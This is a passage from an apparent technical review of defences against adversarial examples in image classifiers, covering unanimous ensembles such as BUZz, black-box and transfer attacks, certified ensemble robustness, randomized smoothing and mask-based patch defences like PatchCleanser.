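A member that the attacker does not have can still protect the system. When Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked three of their four models together, the fourth classified 96.9% of the altered images correctly. A unanimity rule that included the fourth model would have rejected nearly all of these images for as long as the defender kept that model secret.

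## Unanimous voting with secret image transformations

The attacker in Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiment lacked only one of the four models. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the attacker lacks all of them. The system, called BUZz (short for "buffer zones"), runs two, four or eight networks, gives each a differently transformed version of the image, and answers only if all of them assign it to the same class. The defender keeps the transformations and the networks' parameters secret.

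### How each network sees the image

Each member first computes c(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A mixes the pixel values and the vector b shifts them. It then enlarges the result and passes it to a convolutional network trained on images transformed in the same way. The defender draws A and b at random for each member and then keeps them fixed.

On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, both A and b are random. On CIFAR-10, a random A reduced accuracy too much, even when the networks were trained on the mixed images, so Mahmood and colleagues used an A that leaves the image unchanged. There, b is a fixed random pattern that shifts 35% of the pixels by up to half the brightness range. The eight members also resize the 32×32 picture to different widths, from 32 pixels (no change) to 104.

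The designers wanted an alteration η, built against some other network, to reach each member in a different form. Since c(x + η) = c(x) + Aη, a random A scrambles η differently for each member. On CIFAR-10, however, Aη is simply η, so every member receives the same alteration, enlarged by a different amount for each member except one, which receives it at its original size. The random pattern changes the underlying picture, and therefore what each network learns, but not the alteration.

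### What a buffer zone is

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat little by little in one direction. Network A switches from "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 2, and network B at a distance of 5. An attack on A alone succeeds just beyond 2. If the system requires both networks to agree, it outputs "cat" up to 2, ⊥ between 2 and 5 (the buffer zone), and "dog" beyond 5. The attacker then needs a change two and a half times as large as for A alone, which may exceed the limit ε.

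The zone lowers clean accuracy, because some unaltered images lie inside it. Its protection is also limited by its narrowest part. If both networks switch to "dog" at a distance of 3 in another direction, a joint attack that finds this direction needs to move the image only that far. Mahmood and colleagues mapped the zones around a CIFAR-10 image along two directions, the average of the networks' gradients and a random one. The map shows that the zones exist, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a map of two directions gives little evidence of how thin the zones become elsewhere. The designers argue that an attacker without the parameters will have trouble finding the thin places.

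A single network can have a buffer zone too, and creating one needs no retraining. If the network outputs a label only when its highest class probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, it rejects images near its decision boundaries, where two or more classes share the probability.

### What the attacker knows

Mahmood and colleagues let the attacker know how BUZz works, which distribution the random transformations come from, and what architecture the networks have. The attacker also has the entire training set and can send BUZz any number of images, but gets back only a class or ⊥, without probabilities. The attack, which they call a mixed black-box attack, builds a substitute:

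1. Send the training images to BUZz and record its answers.
2. Train the substitute on those images and answers.
3. Make a new copy of each image by moving its pixel values by 0.1, in directions chosen from the substitute's gradients.
4. Send the copies to BUZz, add them to the training set and train again, for four rounds in all.
5. Attack the substitute with six standard methods and submit the results to BUZz.

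The substitute was one small convolutional network without transformations. The researchers measured success on the first 1,000 test images that BUZz had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack changed each pixel value by 0.05 of the full range, or about 13 brightness steps. On Fashion-MNIST, it changed each value by three times as much.

### One number for cost and protection

A system that rejected everything would never give a wrong answer, so an attack success rate means little without the accuracy lost by adding the defence. Mahmood and colleagues combine the two in a measure called δ. In its definition, p is the clean accuracy of one undefended network, γ is the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence, and α is the attack success rate among images that the system classifies correctly before the attack.

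The defended system gets a share p − γ of clean images right. If the attacker then alters every image, the system still handles a share (p − γ)(1 − α) properly, where ⊥ counts as a proper response to an altered image. The drop from the original accuracy is

δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α.

The term γ is the loss that the defence itself causes, and (p − γ)α is the loss to successful attacks. For eight networks on CIFAR-10, p = 0.93, γ = 0.17 and α = 0.07, so δ = 0.17 + 0.76 × 0.07 ≈ 0.22, most of which is γ. For four networks, γ = 0.12 and α = 0.14, so δ = 0.12 + 0.81 × 0.14 ≈ 0.23.

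The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, which was the most effective of the six attacks against these systems. The δ values are calculated from the rounded figures beside them, so some differ from the published values by 0.01.

| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 93% | 72% | 0.67 |
| One transformed network | 90% | 56% | 0.53 |
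| VGG-16 and ResNet-56, no transformations | 85% | 37% | 0.39 |
| BUZz, two networks | 85% | 32% | 0.35 |
| BUZz, four networks | 81% | 14% | 0.23 |
| BUZz, eight networks | 76% | 7% | 0.22 |
| One ordinary network, threshold 0.95 | 85% | 23% | 0.28 |
| One ordinary network, threshold 0.99 | 79% | 11% | 0.23 |

Each doubling of the number of networks lowers clean accuracy by four or five points but brings a smaller reduction in attack success. Going from one transformed network to two cuts attack success by 24 points, while going from four to eight cuts it by only 7. If each member failed independently 56% of the time, the attack would succeed 31% of the time against two members, close to the measured 32%, but only 1% of the time against eight, where the measured rate is 7%. The comparison is rough because the systems start from different sets of correctly classified images, but it suggests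 that a small set of alterations fools nearly every member.

The designers use the pair of different architectures as evidence that varying the architecture alone does not give enough protection. The pair is weak evidence for transformations, because two transformed copies of ResNet-56 did only five points better at the same clean accuracy. Requiring two networks to agree seems to matter more here than how they differ.

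The measure δ weights a rejected clean image the same as a successful attack and assumes that the attacker alters every image. If the attacker alters only a share q of them, the loss becomes γ + q(p − γ)α for BUZz and 0.67q for the undefended network. Eight networks then have a lower loss than the undefended network only when q exceeds about 28%. This threshold would be lower for a defender who considers wrong answers much worse than rejections. δ also doesn't account for an attacker who only wants to block the system, since a forced ⊥ counts as a successful defence.

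Measured by δ, eight networks were no better than the undefended network against targeted attacks. These attacks succeeded against the undefended network only 19% of the time, giving a δ of 0.18. Eight networks reduced the success rate to 3%, but the loss of clean accuracy raised δ to 0.19. Mahmood and colleagues explain that a targeted attack often has to cross the regions of other classes before it reaches the chosen one, so those regions already act as a kind of buffer zone.

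### What the extra networks add

BUZz's multiple networks add very little on CIFAR-10. One ordinary network with a threshold of 0.99 has nearly the same δ as four or eight networks. At a clean accuracy of 85%, the single network with a threshold of 0.95 let through 23% of attacks, while the two-network version of BUZz let through 32%. The eight-network version also needs much more computation, because the work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, and the eight enlarged images together have about 40 times as many pixels as the original.

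The results were different on Fashion-MNIST, where the single network with a threshold of 0.99 kept 85% clean accuracy but let through 50% of attacks. Two transformed networks had the same clean accuracy and let through 33%, while eight let through 11% but had a clean accuracy of 77%. A hybrid of two transformed networks, one with a threshold of 0.95, came close to the eight with much less computation. It let through 15% of attacks at 78% clean accuracy.

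Mahmood and colleagues attribute the threshold's failure to the simplicity of the dataset. The size of the alterations may also have contributed, because larger ones can make a single network confident in the wrong class. They point out that an attacker could do this deliberately by making examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. That method had worked against feature squeezing and the noise-trained ensemble. The BUZz experiments did not include this attack on either the single network or the eight networks, so the tie on CIFAR-10 was shown only for attacks that use standard settings.

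### Stronger and weaker attackers

In a larger test, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, compared nine defences against attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. This was not an independent check of BUZz, because three of its four authors (Mahmood, Phuong Ha Nguyen and Marten van Dijk) had also designed BUZz. They report each defence's gain over an undefended network, from which the attack success rates follow. These are the rates for the momentum attack on CIFAR-10:

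| What the attacker has | One ordinary network | BUZz, two networks | BUZz, eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training data, and queries | 20.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 25%, and queries | 40.3% | 17.2% | 2.9% |
| 50%, and queries | 57.4% | 25.8% | 5.3% |
| 75%, and queries | 60.8% | 26.4% | 5.8% |
| 100%, and queries | 74.1% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| 100%, but no queries | 61.6% | 30.1% | 10.8% |

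More data helped the attacker against every system, though the two-network version levelled off at around 25% once the attacker had half the data.

The last row is odd because queries helped the attacker against the ordinary network, but against BUZz the attacker did better without them, by training a substitute on the original labels. The same thing happened in the first BUZz experiments, where the attack on eight networks succeeded 10% of the time without queries and 7% with them. Mahmood and colleagues nonetheless write that the attack without queries is never the stronger one. Since the strongest attack they tried on CIFAR-10 succeeded 10% of the time, δ for eight networks rises to about 0.25, roughly the same as for four. They did not run the attack without queries on the single network with a threshold, so its 0.23 may be too favourable.

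A likely reason is that the attacker discards every image that BUZz rejects with the answer ⊥. *Beware the Black-Box* explains that the attacker does this because the substitute has no such class. This leaves less training data and wastes information, since ⊥ means that the members disagree on that image. The paper leaves open whether an attack that used these answers would do better.

Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 percentage points on each dataset. ADP, an ensemble whose members are trained to have different second choices, did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, where the momentum attack succeeded 85% of the time. The two defences that improved by more than 25 points on CIFAR-10 were BUZz and a statistical test called "The Odds are Odd", and both can reject an image. This helps them partly because of how the comparison is scored, since a defence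 that cannot reject images gets credit for an altered image only by classifying it correctly.

### Attacks that survive a transformation

BUZz relies on the idea that the same alteration will not fool networks trained on differently transformed images. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained one network on ordinary digits and 14 others on digits shifted, flipped or rotated in a different way for each network. They then attacked each network in turn, undid its transformation on the altered digit, and tested the digit on the other networks.

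Attacks made with PGD transferred 59.71% of the time on average. The most transferable ones, from a network trained on digits shifted to the top left, fooled the others 76.84% of the time. A voting system of the 14 transformed networks classified 99.70% of clean digits correctly, but these attacks cut its accuracy to 16.74%. An attacker who knew nothing about the transformations could still cut the system's accuracy to 33.24% by using PGD on the ordinary network, which was not part of the system.

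Attacks that make the smallest possible change hardly transferred between networks. Images altered by DeepFool, one such attack, fooled other networks 1% to 4% of the time and barely affected the vote. The members looked well separated only because each attack was computed for one member alone. When Liao and colleagues combined the alterations for all the members not yet fooled, with DeepFool as the starting point, the vote's accuracy fell to 15.68%.

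Liao and colleagues also tried transformations that lose information, such as blurring, compression and added noise. Under the one-step attack, 14 networks of this kind scored 76.08%, compared with 69.44% for the 14 with reversible changes. Using 56 information-losing networks instead of 14 added less than two points. They conclude that whatever robustness the method has comes mainly from the lost information, not from having many members. The comparison is uneven, though, because they attacked the information-losing networks only with examples built on the ordinary network. An attacker can often get past a transformation that has no usable gradient by computing the gradient as if the transformation left the image unchanged.

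These results do not carry over directly to BUZz, even though someone who knows its transformations can reverse almost all of them, since enlarging a picture loses nothing and a fixed pattern can be subtracted. The attack could change each pixel of the digits by up to 0.3 of the full range, and the system took a vote without being able to reject. After the most transferable attack, the most resistant of the 14 networks still got 35% of the digits right, so a unanimity rule would have accepted a wrong answer on at most 65% of them, and fewer if the networks made different mistakes. Extra members helped BUZz but not the voting system because, under unanimity, a new member can only remove wrong answers, though it also leads to more rejections. In a vote, a new member may join a majority that is already wrong.

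### A transformer paired with a convolutional network

Two members with different enough designs might not need transformations. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured the transfer of adversarial examples among vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (large convolutional networks first trained on a very large photo collection). They used the best of three attacks for each pair of models, with limits of about 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 on ImageNet.

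| Attack built on | Tested on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Transfer model (BiT-M-R50) | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) | Big Transfer model (BiT-M-R50) | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

Attacks generally transferred poorly between the three kinds of model and well within each kind, with exceptions such as two Big Transfer models between which only 25% to 28% of attacks transferred on ImageNet. Low transfer between kinds did not require a transformer in the pair, since attacks also transferred poorly from Big Transfer models to ordinary ResNets.

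Under a unanimity rule, a pair like this would lose far less clean accuracy than BUZz on CIFAR-10. The transformer in the table classifies 99.1% of clean images correctly and the Big Transfer model 97.5%. Even if they never erred on the same image, both would be right on 96.6%, compared with 85% for two BUZz networks. An attacker with access to only one of the two models would do best to craft adversarial examples on the transformer, and could get a wrong answer accepted on at most 42.5% of the images that both models had classified correctly.

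Mahmood and colleagues tested a simple ensemble of the two kinds of model and found it very robust to black-box attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. It was not secure against a new white-box attack they built, which blends the gradients of both kinds. Each model on its own had already fallen to 0% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks.

The black-box result predates stronger attacks. The 2021 experiments relied on three attacks, including the momentum attack. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which used the same 16-step limit on large photographs, images made with the OPS attack on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer about six times as often as those made with the momentum attack.

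### Whether the secrecy is realistic

Mahmood and colleagues defend their attacker model by comparing BUZz to a cipher, whose design is public and whose key is secret. Many online services do keep their models private, so it is reasonable to ask what a defence achieves under that condition. But BUZz's secrets protect it less well than a key protects a good cipher. An attacker who guesses such a key almost correctly learns nothing useful, while attacks built on a substitute that only roughly resembles BUZz fool the eight-network version on about 10% of CIFAR-10 images and the two-network version on about 32%. BUZz's secrets are also harder to replace after a leak, because the operator must retrain up to eight networks, whereas a key can be changed at once. Mahmood and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove BUZz's security by linking it to a hard computational problem, as cryptographers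 do.

Secrecy is hardest to keep when the model runs on a customer's phone or in a car, where the owner can extract the parameters. Someone who has them can use the joint attack of He and colleagues unchanged, because gradients pass easily through an enlargement and a fixed pattern. Mahmood and colleagues expect the buffer zones to hold up even if the transformations become known, but they tested neither that case nor a white-box attack.

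Some attacks that don't require knowing the secret transformations could do better than the ones BUZz's designers ran. An attacker could train a private copy of BUZz and attack all its members jointly. The designers considered this infeasible because there are exponentially many possible transformations, but the attacker may not need the right ones. When the designers drew new random transformations five times, the attack results changed by only about one percentage point, so one version of BUZz is probably a good model of another. Attacks on a separately trained copy also sometimes fooled the ensemble of specialists. Newer transfer attacks such as OPS, also untried against BUZz, randomly transform the image while building the alteration, so that it keeps working after changes like the ones BUZz makes.

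Attacks that use only queries need no substitute model. To make BUZz classify a cat as a dog, such an attack can start with a picture of a dog that BUZz accepts and change it towards the picture of the cat in small steps, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still "dog". Mahmood and colleagues left these attacks out because they take many queries, although the attacker they assume has unlimited queries. *Beware the Black-Box* left them out because they do badly against defences that respond at random, but BUZz always gives the same answer for the same image. The original paper notes that an attacker with unlimited access who could trace the boundaries of BUZz's regions would reach the highest possible success rate.

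## Proving that the members cannot all be fooled alike

Mahmood and colleagues could not prove that BUZz is secure, and most of the evidence on the other designs comes from the particular attacks researchers tried. A certified result is a proof that covers every allowed alteration, even when the attacker knows all the parameters. Such proofs exist for systems that combine several networks resistant to different misclassifications, and for systems that run a single network on copies of the image with different parts blanked out.

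### One certified member has a veto

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines robustness separately for each way of combining the members. Let x be an image with correct class t, and x′ any altered version of x within the limit ε.

- The ensemble is unanimity-robust on x if no x′ makes all the members give the same wrong class.
- It is majority-robust if no x′ makes more than half of them give the same wrong class.
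- It is averaging-robust if no x′ makes a wrong class come first when the system averages the members' scores.

The first two definitions rule out wrong answers but allow rejections, so an ensemble can be unanimity-robust on an image even if an attacker can force it to answer ⊥.

Methods for certifying a single network already existed, and one certified member is enough to protect a unanimity rule. Suppose a proof shows that member A answers "cat" on every allowed alteration of a cat picture. The members then cannot all agree on a wrong answer, however fragile the others are. More generally, a rule that requires k of m votes is safe once m − k + 1 members have certificates, because the other k − 1 are too few to reach the threshold. A majority vote among five members therefore needs three certified members.

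This test can miss ensembles that are safe. Two members may each be fooled by some alterations, so that neither can be certified, even though no single alteration fools both.

### Certifying the average

Jonas and Evans found a second test that can catch such cases. They proved that if the averaged ensemble is certified on an image, the same members are also certified under a unanimity rule.

For an altered image x′ and a wrong class u, let dᵢ be member i's score for the correct class minus its score for u. If the averaged ensemble is certified, the correct class has the higher average score, so

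d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ > 0.

If every member answered u, every dᵢ would be zero or negative, and so would their sum. At least one member therefore does not answer u. The same argument works for every x′ within the limit and every wrong class, so the members cannot all give the same wrong answer.

The member that holds out can be a different one for each alteration. Suppose that two members have margins of +3 and −1 on one altered image and −1 and +2 on another. The averages are +1 and +0.5, so the averaged ensemble is right both times. Each member is fooled once, but never on the same image as the other. (Jonas and Evans end their printed proof by concluding that some member must be robust by itself. That does not follow, but the theorem doesn't need it.)

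One extreme member can pull the average to a wrong class that the others do not choose, so the unanimous ensemble can be safe even when the average is wrong. Certifying the average therefore gives a lower bound on how often the unanimous ensemble is safe.

Jonas and Evans certified the average with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. The alterations within ε produce a complicated set of possible outputs. The method encloses this set in a larger, simpler one and finds the worst point in it. If the correct class wins even there, the network is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the worst point may lie in the part that the method added. Averaging is a linear operation, so several networks and their average can be written as one larger network that the existing software can handle.

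### A network for each digit

The members were small networks that read MNIST's handwritten digits, each with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. Jonas and Evans trained each one to resist only some confusions between digits. A 10 × 10 table paired every starting digit with every wrong digit an attacker might aim for, and a 1 marked each change the network was trained to resist. In the ensemble of ten, the first member protected images of 0, the second images of 1, and so on. In the best ensemble of two, one member protected 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, which are easily turned into one another, and the other protected the rest.

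No pixel could change by more than 0.1 of the full range, or about 25 brightness steps.

| Networks | Rule | Certified | Wrong answers on clean images | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, protecting all digits | None | 72.7% | 5.0% | None |
| Two | Unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Two | Average | 78.1% | 3.0% | None |
| Five | Unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Five | Average | 85.3% | 1.7% | None |
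| Ten | Unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten | Average | 85.6% | 1.5% | None |

The unanimity rows use the test that looks for one certified member. By the theorem, the slightly higher figures for averaging also hold for the unanimous ensembles. Only unanimity among ten networks had near-zero error. It gave one wrong answer in 1,000, a 6 that all ten networks classified as a 1. Its clean accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 95.0% for the single network and 98.5% for the average of ten. Some of the gain from using more networks may come from their combined size, since the single network had the same design as each member.

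Requiring unanimity suits these specialists because any one of them can block a wrong answer by disagreeing. The member that protected images of 3 was certified on 84.2% of the 3s but on only 8.5% of all images. When an attacker alters a 3, that member will usually still classify it as a 3, and there is no need to decide in advance which member to trust. Abbasi and Gagné's specialists could not block an answer this way, because their rule ignored any member that had not learned the class the attacker was aiming for.

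The same design is nearly useless for certifying a majority vote, because only one of the five members protects each digit and a majority certificate needs three. Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images this way. Their result shows only that certifying the members separately cannot prove a majority vote safe, not that the vote would fail.

Members trained to resist different target digits did much worse. One was trained to resist attacks aimed at even digits and the other to resist attacks aimed at odd digits, and Jonas and Evans certified only 35.6% of images for the pair. The pair could be much safer than this figure suggests, because neither of the two tests checks each wrong digit separately. Under unanimity, an attack fails if, for each wrong digit, at least one member cannot be made to give it, and the pair was trained to meet this condition. The odd-digit member was certified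 against every odd target on 86.5% of images.

### Why these proofs stay small

Wong and Kolter's method is fast because it approximates. Jonas and Evans also tried an exact method, which translates each network into a set of equations and searches for the smallest alteration that fools it. They ran it on 100 digits with two very shallow networks without convolutional layers, and allowed 240 seconds for each digit. The averaged pair withstood larger alterations than either network alone, but the method took far too long on deeper networks.

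*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single bounded alteration to an image can fool every network in a given set. No known method can decide this in every case without the work growing faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof starts from a question already known to be NP-hard, which is whether some input to a single network, within given ranges, produces outputs within given ranges. For each limit on an input or output, the proof constructs a classifier that errs exactly when the limit holds. An alteration that fools all the classifiers therefore meets all the limits at once, so anyone who could quickly check the ensemble could quickly answer the original question.

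NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so many ensembles may be easier. But Gross and colleagues tested their exact procedure only on two-class problems with digits and traffic signs, and Jonas and Evans tested only on MNIST. The approximate method is faster, but its enclosing set tends to grow looser with every layer, so it may certify very little on a large network even if the network is robust.

### A certificate from noise

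*CEAR*, the ensemble that combines its members' outputs with fixed weights or a geometric median, avoids this obstacle by treating the whole ensemble as a single classifier F. Its certificate comes from randomised smoothing, which needs no knowledge of what is inside F:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run F on every copy and take the most common class.
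3. From the counts, work out a lower bound p on the probability that F gives this class. If p is not above one half, reject the image.
4. Otherwise the answer is certified against every alteration of L2 size below R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and raising p to 0.99 increases it to 1.16. The formula holds because altering the image by δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, which still overlaps heavily with the original cloud. At worst, the probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Because p is estimated from random samples, the certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that the designer chooses.

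The certificate requires a simple majority among the noisy copies, but no agreement among the networks. Combining five networks makes F's answer steadier under noise, which raises p. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, smoothing one network certified 37% of images at an L2 size of 0.5, and the best version of CEAR certified 51%. With σ = 1 and a size of 1.0, the figures were 11% and 20%. For comparison, the alterations that He and colleagues used to beat feature squeezing on the same dataset had a mean size of 0.601. The five networks took about five times as long to run as one. CEAR's training is also meant to reduce transfer between the members, but its certificate would hold even if every attack transferred.

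### Covering the sticker

The second family of proofs concerns a different attack, the patch attack. The attacker may change the pixels inside one small region but must leave the rest of the image alone, as when someone puts a sticker on a road sign. Only the area of the patch is limited, so its pixels can change by any amount, even from black to white.

Suppose a defender makes many copies of the image and blanks out a different square in each, choosing the squares so that at least one covers any possible patch completely. Write x ⊙ m for image x with square m blanked. If m covers the patch, then

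x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m,

since the two images differ only in pixels that are now blank. The model gives this copy the same answer that it would have given without the attack. If the model classifies every masked copy of the clean image correctly, then at least one copy of the attacked image also gets the correct class. A unanimity rule must therefore give the right answer or reject. As in the proof for averages, which member resists depends on the attack, and the defender never needs to know which one it is.

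McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, built a detector on this idea. They assumed a patch of at most 5×5 pixels and slid a 7×7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time. An MNIST image has 22×22 positions for the square, so each image takes 484 model runs. Requiring all 484 copies to agree would reject many clean images, because one error is enough to cause a rejection, so they let neighbouring copies vote in groups. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it normally covers the patch from nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3×3 block. In the simplest version, a block votes for a class if all nine copies agree on it and otherwise abstains. The system answers if all the votes are for one class and rejects the image if two classes get votes.

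An image is certified if every block votes for the correct class when there is no patch. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one block consists entirely of copies that hide it, so that block still votes correctly. If the attack makes any other block vote for a wrong class, the system rejects the image. But the proof fails if even one block abstains on the clean image, because the attacker could put the patch where that block's copies hide it and might make all the other blocks vote for the same wrong class.

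The guarantee has a small gap at the edges of the image. Only one of the 484 squares fully covers a patch in the very corner, so the patch can influence every block of nine. Letting the squares extend past the edge would close the gap but require more model runs.

In the full version, a block votes for a class if the model's average confidence in it, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold τ. Unlike in an ordinary vote, raising this threshold makes the system reject fewer clean images, because more blocks abstain and fewer object. It also makes certification harder, because certification requires every block to vote.

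| Setting | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low τ | 95.1% | 94.9% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Middle τ | 99.0% | 75.8% | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| High τ | 99.4% | 64.2% | 92.4% | 43.8% |

"Certified" here means that the system answers the clean image correctly and that no 5×5 patch can make it give a wrong answer, though a patch can still make it reject the image. The defence hardly worked unless the model was also trained on partly blanked images.

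### Recovering the right answer

A driverless car can't decline to read a sign. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) used a second round of masks to find the correct answer instead of rejecting the image. It also used fewer and larger masks. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, a mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to leave no gap. A patch of 32×32 pixels covers 2% of a 224×224 photograph. With six masks in each direction, each mask has to be 64 pixels wide, which makes 36 masks that each hide about 8% of the picture.

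The system first classifies the 36 masked copies. If they all get the same class, it returns that class. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose class differs from the most common one and adds a second mask, trying each mask in turn. If all the resulting images get the same class as that copy, the system returns that copy's class. If no copy passes this test, it returns the most common class.

An image is certified if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, where a pair may be the same mask twice. There are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 such combinations. The system could give a wrong answer in three ways, and the condition excludes each of them:

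1. All 36 copies agree on a wrong class. One of the masks covers the patch, and the copy with that mask gets the correct class.
2. A dissenter with a wrong class passes the second round. One of the second masks covers the patch, so that result is correct and breaks the agreement.
3. The most common class is wrong and no dissenter passes. The copy whose first mask covers the patch is a dissenter with the correct class. Nothing of the patch is left in it, so every second mask gives the correct class too, and it passes.

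Rejecting requires the clean image to survive any one mask, and recovering the answer requires it to survive any two. The second condition is stricter, so fewer images meet it. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a 2% patch, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images and had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, against 84.8% for the undefended model. Xiang and colleagues ran the Minority Reports detector with the same masks, and it reached 74.3% when rejections counted as successes. At settings that kept its clean accuracy near 84%, however, it certified only about 60%, no more than PatchCleanser did without rejecting anything. (A general theorem also limits how much a right to reject can gain.)

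A clean image usually needs 36 model runs, plus up to 36 more for each run that disagrees with the others. The average time was 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress on ImageNet since then has been modest. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a jump to 75.5% with a single round of masks, but its proofs do not support that figure. They show that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the system then picks the right class. The masks are placed so that exactly six cover any patch. If the labels for the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the system gives that class. Otherwise it gives the most common one. Suppose the model labels a cat picture "cat" in the six copies where the patch is covered. A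 worst-case attacker controls the labels for all the other copies, and can make one of them "cat" and the rest "dog". "Cat" then appears seven times, no class appears exactly six times, and the system answers "dog". A real patch may not allow such fine control, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

Their 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached, and one round of masks can guarantee a right answer or a rejection. The method also takes more computation than a single round suggests, because the paper's formula requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies for a 2% patch. In the same comparison, Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9% for PatchCleanser with a classifier trained on harder masks, which is a more believable best figure for a system that always answers.

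Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images whose correct labels are known, but an operator would rather know whether a newly arrived image is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking methods can never certify a successfully attacked image. The patch has changed the model's answer for the whole image, while the copy with the patch covered still gets the original answer, so the check for agreement fails. MRCert applies up to four masks at once and estimates from the results whether the image contains no patch or one. In a test on ImageNet with patches 16 pixels wide, it gave a correct, certified answer on 35.1% of the images that the attack had made the model misclassify. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

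The extra masks make the condition harder to meet on clean images, as the last two rows of the next table show. All figures are for ImageNet and a patch 32 pixels wide.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, trained on harder masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask (certificate not proved) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
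| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Road signs, the usual example of a target for stickers, are hard to certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of images. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the number, so 30, 50 and 80 look alike. On one of the two networks, each of the four central masks raised the error to between 50% and 59%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

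Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50. The proof is unchanged, because it holds for any classifier. On signs with real patches, made against the undefended networks, the normally trained ResNet-50 was 76.6% accurate without the defence and 74.6% with it, so the masks reduced accuracy slightly more than the patches had. After the new training, its accuracy with the defence was 85.7%. Further training may not add much for some signs, since a classifier cannot read a number that the two masks hide completely.

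### What the masks assume

Defenders can measure low transfer between trained networks, but they can't guarantee that it will last, and it does not stop a joint attack. A covered copy contains none of the attacker's pixels, so a joint attack cannot change the model's output on it, even if the attacker knows the masks, the model and the voting rule or has a better attack algorithm.

The guarantee depends on the limits placed on the patch. The defender has to guess the patch's maximum size in advance, and if the patch is larger than that, there may be no mask that covers it completely. The defence can allow for more kinds of attack, but it then certifies fewer images. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two covering 1% each. For a single patch covering 1%, the figure was 68.2% if the patch had to be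 square and 49.8% if it could be any rectangle.

Masks provide no guarantee against an alteration spread thinly over the whole picture. Each masked copy keeps most of the altered pixels, so an attacker can still attack all the copies at once.

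## A theorem on how much rejection can gain

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a system that may reject images has only a limited advantage over one that must always name the right class. If a system gives either the right answer or ⊥ for every alteration up to size ε, anyone with enough computing time could turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is right for every alteration up to ε/2. Computing time aside, the option to reject can therefore at most double the perturbation size that a system withstands. Since researchers have measured the robustness of ordinary classifiers for years, the theorem also offers a quick way to spot implausibly strong claims about rejection.

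### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let x be a random image, y its correct class and d the measure of distance. The robust risk of a classifier f is the share of images for which some allowed alteration produces a wrong answer:

R(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

Tramèr uses the word "detector" for a classifier g that can also answer ⊥. Its robust risk with rejection is

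R⊥(g, ε) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ y, or g(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

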